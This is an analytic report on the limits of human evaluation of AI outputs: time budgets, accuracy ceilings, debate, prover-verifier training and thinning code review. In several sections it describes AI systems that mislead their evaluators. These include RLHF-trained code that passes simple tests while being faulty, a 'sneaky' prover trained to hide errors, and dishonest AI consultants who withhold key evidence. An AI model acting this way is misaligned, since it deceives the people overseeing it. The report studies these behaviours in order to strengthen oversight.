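| 0.5 | 81% | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 0.1 | 22% | 29 | 58 minutes |
| 0.01 | 2% | 299 | 10 hours |

When each test has a small probability p of revealing an error, an evaluator needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of finding it. An error that is ten times less likely to show up in a test therefore takes about ten times as long to find.

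Here, only time limits the evaluator's accuracy. If half the programs are faulty and she accepts every program that passes her tests, her accuracy is 1 − 0.5(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a test exposes a faulty program and n is the number of tests. This is the accuracy curve from the start of this report, with a ceiling of 100%. Subtler errors lower p, so the curve climbs more slowly, but enough tests will still find them.

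The model also gives a rough prediction for Wen and colleagues' programmers. If they found errors only by testing, a false positive rate of 29.6% after 2.4 tests means that each test had about a 40% chance of exposing an error. After RLHF the rate was 47.9%, which implies a chance of about 26%. At those rates, finding 95% of errors would take six tests for the initial model's programs and ten for the trained model's. Evaluators could then offset the effect of RLHF by running four more tests per program, which would take eight minutes at two minutes per test.

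### Why more of the same tests may not help

That prediction is probably far too optimistic, because it assumes the tests are independent. In the pilot, evaluators wrote simple tests and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate them, Wen and colleagues rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. The verdicts from this method had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

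RLHF therefore favoured programs that pass simple tests, whether or not they work. If a faulty program passes one simple test, its bug is probably one that simple tests miss, so the program will probably pass the next simple test too.

To see how much this could matter, suppose faulty programs have either a shallow bug, which each simple test exposes half the time, or a deep bug, which simple tests never expose. If 13% of the initial model's faulty programs had deep bugs, evaluators writing 2.4 tests would accept about 29% of its faulty programs, as they actually did. Removing every program that fails either of two simple tests would eliminate three quarters of those with shallow bugs but none of those with deep bugs, raising the deep-bug share of the remaining faulty programs to 37%. Evaluators would then accept 49% of the faulty programs, close to the 47.9% that Wen and colleagues found.

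The close match depends on assuming that a simple test exposes half of the shallow bugs, and removing programs only crudely imitates RLHF. But both models roughly fit the data, and they make opposite predictions about the effect of more time. If tests are independent, ten are enough to find 95% of the trained model's errors, but if some bugs are deep, even a thousand simple tests would find only 63%.

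The programs that fooled people look more like the second case. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the initial model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

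The trained model's code was also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. It contained fewer of the mistakes they usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Extra time would therefore help mainly if evaluators spent it on a different kind of test. For example, an evaluator could write a second program that is slow but obviously correct, then compare its outputs with those of the program being checked on thousands of random inputs. This might take half an hour and find errors that a full day of testing simple examples would miss.

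It isn't clear that evaluators would do this just because they had more time. Software testers tend to write tests that confirm the behaviour they expect rather than tests that might reveal a failure, according to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017). In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues say such testers design relatively more tests that are consistent with the specification than inconsistent with it. For example, someone testing a calendar might enter plenty of valid dates but never try 31 February.

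*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an earlier experiment by Salman and colleagues in which time pressure did not significantly increase this bias. The evidence is mixed, though, because the paper also cites studies of criminal investigators and legal judgement in which time pressure made people rely more on what they already believed. If testers choose the same kinds of tests with or without pressure, a longer limit alone will mostly lead them to run more tests of those kinds.

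More time does help testers overall. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reports Mäntylä and Itkonen's finding that manual testers were less effective but more efficient under time pressure, as we would expect if testers start with the most productive checks. The review also describes an experiment on buying software in which people searched for information best when they were short of time and had to justify their choice in writing. But requiring written reasons can't be a complete remedy, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to give them too.

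### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train models to write solutions that take less time to check, instead of giving evaluators more time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first describes a model rewarded only for correct final answers. During training, the model's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They took longer and made nearly twice as many errors on solutions written after this training as on those written before it.

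Wen and colleagues found that training on true correctness did little harm, but their reading model's explanations weren't very convincing after that training either, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Their finding therefore conflicts with this result less than it first seems to. In both experiments, the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanation, and such a reward can leave explanations unhelpful without making wrong answers more persuasive.

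The alternative that Kirchner and colleagues developed uses a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores them. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
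2. They tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, the two simple tests never changed, and code with a bug that got past them earned the reward every time.

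In the ideal outcome, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution that any similar prover could write (soundness). Soundness means a false positive rate of zero, even against a model trained to cause mistakes. Real models only approximate this ideal. The method failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiments, perhaps because it couldn't follow the solutions. It also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover.

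The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although no person took part in the training. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and reached correct verdicts faster. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's and correct much more often.

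Checkable solutions probably saved the contractors time rather than raising the accuracy they could have reached without a time limit. Most adults can solve a grade-school maths problem themselves in a few minutes, so with enough time the contractors could presumably have judged even the badly written solutions. Kirchner and colleagues used only the 45-second limit in this experiment, so they didn't test this. On problems too hard for the evaluator to solve, a checkable solution might also raise the accuracy possible without a time limit.

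Kirchner and colleagues' method produced checkable solutions, but it improved accuracy only half as much as training on correct answers alone. They call this loss the legibility tax. A developer who uses the method can judge answers more easily but has more wrong ones to reject.

The same training also produced a model that was good at hiding mistakes when told to. In a pilot, ten contractors with a one-minute limit judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

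### Separate models for solving and explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax came from using the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use a separate model for each task. They first train a solver to get the right answer. Then they train a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing.

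On 1,024 maths problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's own 57.0%. A single model trained with a version of the older method was right only 22.3% of the time. The translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not have people judge them, so we don't know how much checking time they save.

Another approach is to reward reasoning that a different model can continue. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a method that cuts off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. The model earns extra reward if a second model can reach the right answer from there.

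Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a similar idea to compare 12 existing models. They gave small models part of a larger model's reasoning on problems the larger models had solved, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. Clear exceptions included Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

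The most useful reasoning was often long and repetitive, while some of the concise models left out steps that a weaker reader needed. An evaluator may therefore spend longer on a short solution with gaps than on a longer one she can follow line by line. In maths and logic, the more useful reasoning was also easier for weak models to verify, but this link was weaker for factual questions. Roytburg and colleagues tested only AI readers, and people might find the repetition more burdensome.

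## Errors that more time does not correct

Clearer solutions and longer time limits help an evaluator who could have reached the right verdict with enough effort. Other mistakes remain even after she has taken all the time she wants. We have to specify what stays fixed as her time increases before we can tell whether such a mistake is impossible to correct or would just take a great deal of time and effort.

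### What a ceiling measures

For an evaluator e with tools s, the ceiling is the limit of her accuracy curve A(t):

c(e, s) = lim A(t) as t → ∞.

Nobody can observe this limit, because researchers can only measure accuracy at several long verification times. A curve that is flat between one and two hours might still rise later.

Her employer could also replace her or buy her better tools. Let C(d) be the highest accuracy achievable by date d with any evaluators, any tools and any amount of money. If the target accuracy is between c(e, s) and C(d), this evaluator can't reach it, but her employer can buy it at some price. If the target is above C(d), no amount of money is enough by that date.

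The idea that every ceiling can be passed with enough time and effort can then be tested. If so, for every target below 100%, there must be some date by which C(d) exceeds it.

### A lay judge and a specialist proof

Suppose someone who last studied mathematics at school has to decide whether a 60-page proof in number theory is correct. The proof is in ordinary prose, so she can't run it through a proof checker, and half of the proofs she might receive contain a fatal error.

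After an hour, the evaluator knows little more than how the proof looks, and her accuracy is about 50%. After a week, she has looked up some of the vocabulary and might notice a miscopied formula, so her accuracy rises to perhaps 52%. A researcher who tested her after an hour, a day and a week would see almost no improvement and might well report a ceiling just above chance.

Given six years, she takes a degree, specialises in this branch of number theory and returns to the proof. After a month of reading, she can judge such proofs with 95% accuracy.

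It is hard to say whether a lay judge who has become a number theorist is still the same evaluator, even though she is the same person. If her employer had sent the proof to a different number theorist at the start, nobody would have called this giving the lay judge more time. But there is no obvious day when she became a different evaluator, because the first week changed her too. Even the hurried readers of QuALITY improved by 19 points with practice.

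One workable rule is to count hours as checking time if what the evaluator learns helps only with this proof, and as training if it would also help her judge other proofs. Training produces a new evaluator with a new curve of accuracy over time. Most studying does some of both, so a paper that reports an accuracy ceiling should state what its evaluators knew at the start and how much they could learn along the way.

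The rule also affects how many hours each judgment takes. Six years of study at 1,600 hours a year is 9,600 hours, and a month's reading adds 160. If she judges only one proof, it takes 9,760 hours. If she judges a hundred, each takes 256. An employer who hires an existing specialist pays for only 160 hours, though at a higher rate. The missing knowledge therefore limits the accuracy of a lay judge who must answer within a week, but a mathematics journal can routinely pay for a specialist who has it.

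### What money and waiting can supply

The lay judge lacked knowledge that other people already had. Evaluators can also lack things that no training would give them.

| What is missing | Example | Would money help? | Would calendar time help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that can be learned | A lay judge reads a specialist proof | Yes, by hiring a specialist | Yes, if she studies |
| Access to the data or process behind the output | A report describes an experiment but omits the logs | Sometimes, by buying the data or repeating the experiment | Not by itself |
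| An agreed standard of correctness | Two architects disagree about which floor plan is better | No, it only buys more opinions | Only if people come to agree |
| Facts that do not exist yet | An AI system predicts next year's harvest | Very little, since it only buys better forecasts | Yes, by waiting |

An evaluator who has a report but not the experiment's logs could reread the report for a month and still not know whether the runs took place. With the logs, she might need ten minutes. If someone has deleted the logs, her employer may be able to pay for a repeat of the experiment. But nobody can repeat a survey taken the day after an earthquake, so if its records are gone, more time or money won't help her check it.

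Sometimes the researchers themselves restrict access. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a test on 304 difficult medical cases in which 21 physicians averaged 20% and an AI system scored 80% to 85.5%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. Their score measures how doctors perform without their usual resources, so it is not evidence of a ceiling on medical judgement.

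Accuracy is undefined where people share no standard of correctness. This affects even reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people who had read the stories to rate the official answers to some of the QuALITY questions. These readers rated 10% of the answers as completely arguable and 3% as wrong. Assuming that a judge would get half of the arguable questions right, Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. A judge could do better only by guessing what the question's author had in mind.

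Professional work is presumably worse in this respect, since GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time after an hour, and some claims in alignment research have no agreed test. An organisation can always set a standard, such as "the client decides", and measure accuracy against it, but someone who rejects the standard has no reason to accept the accuracy figure.

The evidence needed to settle a forecast becomes available only when the outcome is known. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a test called CUSP. Human evaluators vetted its questions with the relevant papers' abstracts in front of them. Anyone with the abstract can mark a forecast in a minute or so, but before the result existed, even the best specialist could only have estimated its probability. Suppose that, on today's evidence, each prediction in a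 batch has a 70% chance of coming true. An evaluator who must call each one right or wrong can't expect to be correct more than 70% of the time, however long she spends. So C(d) stays at 70% until new evidence arrives, and reaches 100% when the outcomes are known.

The claim that enough time and effort would remove any limit on evaluator accuracy holds when evaluators lack knowledge they could learn. It also holds for future facts, if waiting counts as verification time. It fails when the evidence is permanently lost, and it doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer.

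### Half an hour with a search engine

The best-known evidence on errors caused by missing knowledge comes from GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find through a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with full web access, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised.

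If each person knew some of the answers and guessed at random on the other questions, the non-experts knew 12% of the answers and the experts knew 53%, or 65% using the higher figure.

It is tempting to call 34% the non-experts' ceiling, but it is a single point on their curve. Suppose they could eventually have matched the experts' 74%. With four options, the accuracy curve becomes

A(t) = c − (c − 0.25)e^(−t/k),

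and with c = 0.74 it passes through 34% at 30 minutes if k is about 148 minutes. They would then reach 70% after a little over six hours. That seems far too optimistic for questions that take years of training to answer, but the published figures don't rule it out. They do show that the ordinary remedy of half an hour and a search engine gains very little here, whereas QuALITY's readers gained 43 points simply by reading the passage.

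The questions are no longer too hard for AI systems. The best model scored 39% in 2023, and according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, models overtook the experts about a year later. *Theoria* (2026) reports an AI solver that answered 59 of 65 questions correctly (90.8%). Those questions came from GPQA Diamond, a subset limited to questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly, so this score isn't directly comparable with the experts' 65%. Still, a non-expert would now get many more correct answers by copying a model than by researching the questions herself, though she would have no good way of noticing when the model was wrong.

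### Judges who hear AI arguments

If an evaluator lacks knowledge or access, someone who has it could explain the matter to her, but she may not know whether to trust the explanation. Researchers study this problem with debates between two experts and with consultancies, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

| Study | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | Length of a session |
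|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | 2.7 rounds for debate, 4.0 for consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 88% | 78% | Roughly nine minutes |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI models | 70.1%, up from 63.2% | 60.0%, down from 61.4% | About 11 minutes |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | 57.6%, up from 41.3% | 48.8%, down from 51.3% | Up to 600 words to read in a debate |

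In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, only the experts could see the story that the question was about. Michael and colleagues' judges began close to 50–50 and reached 84% accuracy when human debaters showed them an average of 3.5% of the story. Neither team reports a time per judgement, but Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements in over a thousand hours of paid work. If those hours cover all the judgements, each took a little over nine minutes and, at $35 an hour, would have cost between five and six dollars.

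Judges who lack access to evidence can't always make up for it by working harder. In the human consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors involved a dishonest consultant who withheld the key evidence. In Khan and colleagues' study, the figure was 74%. Judges could ask as many questions as the format allowed, but when no contrary evidence appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none. A debate solves this problem because the opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage. Khan and colleagues also found that letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

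Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. This puts a price on time. A judge who says 50% immediately scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, worse than if they had declined to form an opinion. The charge for extra rounds came to at most 0.2, so it doesn't explain the whole difference. Though 74% of the consultancy verdicts were correct, some of the others were confidently wrong, and a judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores about −4.3.

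Some errors in debates do seem to result from a shortage of time. In a third of the errors, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could challenge her reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases.

The later studies used real-world questions on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of those views. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points, but consultancy did not. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

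Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology and arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of these misinformed judges, but only to 57.6%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably 92 people in this group, which would give a 95% range of roughly 47% to 68%, so they may have been no more accurate than chance even after the debate.

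Debate seems to help most when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge can't see. It may help much less when the judge lacks the knowledge to weigh the evidence. The studies don't settle this because they also differ in the length of the debates and the judges' starting opinions, among other things.

### When research strengthens a mistake

In the cases described so far, extra effort is at worst wasted. It may also do harm if an evaluator has already accepted a wrong answer, as many of Wen and colleagues' readers did, and spends the extra time collecting reasons to believe it.

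Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *Confirmation bias*. They paid 106 UK freelancers to each answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.

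GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4, so they would have scored slightly higher by copying GPT-4's answers. The 5,088 answers took roughly 1,700 hours and, at $17.50 per question, cost about $89,000 before bonuses.

On average, the research made people surer of the correct answer, mainly because GPT-4 had usually given it. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they became surer of its wrong answer. This happened even in a later group that earned $15 extra for nearly every correct answer. Those participants could also take more than 20 minutes, but few did.

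A careful reasoner can become more confident in a wrong answer too. Suppose she starts out 75% sure that GPT-4 is right and checks one supporting claim. If 95% of the claims behind right answers are true, compared with 80% of those behind wrong answers, finding that the claim is true raises her confidence to 78%, and finding that it is false lowers it to 43%. When the answer is wrong, she will usually become a little more confident. But her average confidence across many wrong answers falls to 71%, because a false claim lowers her confidence far more than a true one raises it. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident on average, which suggests that they gave too much weight to each detail that checked out.

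Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for participants who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group is small, but the results suggest that 20 minutes was enough for some people to do well, and that seeing GPT-4's answer first may have lowered the scores of the best researchers and raised those of the worst.

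In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people spent about seven minutes per question talking to a chatbot. Some first read arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but not overall. The COVID-19 study found a similar effect of consultancy on confidence. Among judges with mainstream views who started and finished with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20 points after a consultancy and by 10 after a debate.

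None of these experiments randomly varied how long people deliberated, so they can't show that a longer limit would lower accuracy. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether extra time helps or hurts judges who start out wrong. The evidence so far shows that substantial effort can leave accuracy unchanged and make people more certain of their mistakes. In such cases, an employer who relied on evaluators' confidence to decide when they had checked enough would stop too early.

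### Hiring specialists and dividing the work

Instead of a lay judge, an employer can hire a number theorist for the proof and a surgeon for the surgical question, and she can divide work that is too large for one person among several. Large organisations judge work that none of their members could judge alone. On this view, the limit on what one person can judge matters little, and a sound judgement costs whatever the right team charges.

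This is a good reply to most of the evidence above. GPQA's non-experts did badly, but available experts did twice as well. Combining several verdicts can also work. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judges' verdicts on a question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six verdicts take nearly an hour of people's time, about as long as one of QuALITY's careful readers spent on a whole passage, so an employer who had the story could have paid someone to read it instead.

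Adding evaluators helps much less when they make the same mistakes. If each of five fact-checkers is right 75.1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The majority votes in Jain and colleagues' first round were less accurate than that, probably because some sentences were misleading or hard to research for everyone. Khan and colleagues' judges came much closer to the accuracy expected from independent errors, perhaps because each read a separately generated debate, so a poor argument in one debate didn't affect the other judges.

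An employer who can't assess the proof may also be unable to assess the number theorists she hires. If two of them disagree, she is in the same position as Michael and colleagues' judges, who were right 84% of the time with skilled debaters. Specialists also make mistakes in their own field, as the GPQA experts did. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations in some work that had been treated as a reliable standard.

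Dividing the work among specialists can also miss errors in how one part uses another. Suppose chapter 3 of a long proof establishes a result for finite sets and chapter 7 applies it to infinite ones. The specialist on chapter 3 finds nothing wrong, and the specialist on chapter 7 assumes the earlier result covers her case. Going from ten chapters to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs won't depend on each other, but someone has to find out which ones do, and she needs to understand both chapters in each of those pairs.

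Debate researchers worry about a related problem, obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that an honest opponent may suspect a flaw but be unable to point to it. Carro and colleagues mention a proposed form of debate meant to reduce the problem, but they didn't test it with human judges. Michael and colleagues also warn that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge to follow.

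The reply fails completely when no specialist has what the evaluator lacks. No expert can inspect deleted logs, settle a question that has no agreed standard or know next year's harvest. An AI system might also use a method that no person has learned yet. People could presumably become experts in it by studying the system's output, and an employer could pay for their training but would still have to wait for them to finish.

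She could ask another AI system to check the work in the meantime. *Theoria* describes one that approves an answer only if it can turn the reasoning into steps that a judge can check. On the 65 GPQA questions, it approved 34 answers, one of which was wrong. It declined to approve the other 31, although 26 of them were correct. An employer who accepted only approved answers would rarely be misled, but she would still need another way to judge nearly half of the work.

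## How much checking organisations pay for

An employer may be able to buy a sound judgement but decide that it costs more than it is worth. Evaluators who would have done better with more time may therefore be inaccurate because their employer chose not to pay for it.

### When another minute is worth the money

Checking is worth buying until another minute costs more than the errors it prevents. Suppose a minute of checking costs $1, and let V be how many dollars better off the employer is with a correct judgement than with a wrong one. With the accuracy curve from the start of this report, the net value of t minutes of checking is V × A(t) − t. Each extra minute adds less accuracy than the one before, so the employer should stop when the next minute is worth exactly $1. That happens at

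t = k × ln(V(c − 0.5)/k),

where c is the ceiling and k sets how slowly accuracy climbs. Putting this time back into the curve gives an accuracy of c − k/V. The table applies both formulas to the invented models from the earlier example.

| Output | c | k | Value of a correct judgement | Best budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.95 | 3 | $60 | 6.6 min | 90% |
| Newer model, slower checking | 0.95 | 9 | $60 | 9.9 min | 80% |
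| Newer model, lower ceiling | 0.70 | 3 | $60 | 4.2 min | 65% |
| Older model | 0.95 | 3 | $20 | 3.3 min | 80% |
| Newer model, slower checking | 0.95 | 9 | $20 | none | 50% |

When checking becomes three times slower, the employer's best budget rises by half and accuracy still falls from 90% to 80%. The evaluators could get back to 90% in 19.8 minutes, but the extra 9.9 minutes would cost $9.90 and the ten points are worth only $6. They are now 15 points below their ceiling, though someone who saw spending rise while accuracy fell might well conclude that they had reached it.

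If a correct judgement is worth only $20, even the first minute spent checking the slower output is worth no more than it costs. The employer then does best to pay for no checking, and her decisions are no better than a coin toss.

As checking gets slower, the best budget rises and then falls. At $60 per correct judgement, it peaks when k is about 10. When k is 18, the employer should buy 7.3 minutes of checking and accept 65% accuracy, and from k = 27 she should buy none. So a shrinking budget may mean that the work has become either easy to check or too expensive to check.

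In these examples half the outputs are wrong, but most employers check work that is usually right. Suppose a share p of outputs contains a serious error, each missed error costs L dollars, and a minute of checking costs $1. Suppose also that a checker who spends t minutes on an output with an error finds it with probability 1 − e^(−t/k). Ignoring false alarms, the best checking time is k × ln(pL/k) minutes per output. After that much checking, the share of outputs that still contain an error is k/L, which doesn't depend on p.

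For example, let k be 3 and L be $300. If 10% of outputs are faulty, the employer should spend 6.9 minutes checking each one, and 1% will still be faulty afterwards. If a better model makes errors in only 2% of its outputs, she should spend 2.1 minutes on each, and 1% will still be faulty. The better model saves her checking time but doesn't lower the final error rate. If she also uses five times as many outputs, five times as many errors will get through.

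### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

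The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The table converts these and other percentages from the study into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
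| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

The company was therefore getting more human review in total but less for each pull request. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Spending on AI tools rose much faster than the number of reviewers. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code, the main AI tool that developers used, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

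Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after a pull request with AI-authored code was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. One explanation is that the skipped reviews would have found very little, in which case the company was right to save the money. People had already been approving half of all pull requests without comment, and the AI reviewers may have caught some of what people used to catch.

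But a reversal happens only after someone notices a problem, so these measures miss bugs that nobody has found yet. The number of reversals per developer still rose by a factor of 1.4, because there was so much more code. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage. The company could find out more by paying for a thorough human review of some of the pull requests that no person reviewed, and counting the serious errors.

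AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size. Most of the delay could be waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading them.

### The same attention spread over more work

Pull requests in open-source AI projects are also getting less review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026, in 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They detected AI involvement in 17% of pull requests by the end of the later period, a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

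People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. In a typical month, the share was 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use, but this gap depends on the averaging method. Counting every pull request equally gives the most weight to the busiest repositories. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of core contributors instead, the gap disappeared. In February 2026, for example, it was 18 points by the first method and less than two by the second. The lower rate therefore probably comes from some very busy repositories rather than a general habit of merging AI code without human review.

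Review rates changed most among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume alone, so we can't assume that AI wrote their code.

The clearest decline was in the number of comments reviewers left per line of code. In early 2024 they left about four per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700, or 2.8 times as many. A reviewer who writes the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code leaves about 35% as many per line, so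 the figures are close to what we would expect if reviewers' total effort had stayed the same. Some of the decline may have nothing to do with attention, however, because the line counts include automatically generated files and better code needs fewer comments.

Academic peer review has followed a similar course. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has obtained about four reviews per paper since 2021, even as submissions have risen. But since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident.

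Gan uses a simple formula for the share of work that an organisation can check when it has too few evaluators:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human capacity needed).

Here m is the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume. If m is 0.2 and people have half the time they need for the rest, the organisation can check 60% of the work. If the volume doubles, it can check only 40%. The formula helps explain why the software company turned to automated review, since raising m is the only way to keep up with growing volume without hiring. It doesn't account for how good the automated checks are.

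It is hard to tell from comment counts whether thinner review leads to worse decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites better evidence from patent offices. When patent examiners are promoted, their employer gives them fewer hours for each application. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Lost time is a more plausible cause than lost skill, since promoted examiners have more experience than before.

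Naito also calculates how long hiring postpones the shortage. If the amount of checking an organisation needs grows by 30% a year, doubling its staff once delays the shortage by ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito assumes the 30% rate. At the software company, the number of pull requests tripled in little more than a year.

### Five minutes for an exam question

Organisations also limit how much they check reference labels. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025 to test AI models. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers offered question writers a prize pool of $500,000, or an average of $200 for each question in the final set.

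FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, soon had experts and its own software check the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and predictions suggest it would be a solid.

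The organisers then ran their own audits. Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with the official answers 15.4% of the time overall and about 18% of the time in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rose to 25% when a single expert's objection was enough to count a question as doubtful, so the counting rule may explain much of the difference from FutureHouse's 29%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 physics questions that its researchers reviewed closely.

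Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the questions were therefore revised or left as uncertain, but many of the revisions corrected the explanation or the formatting, and about half of the questions that failed the first check had valid answers. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, on average.

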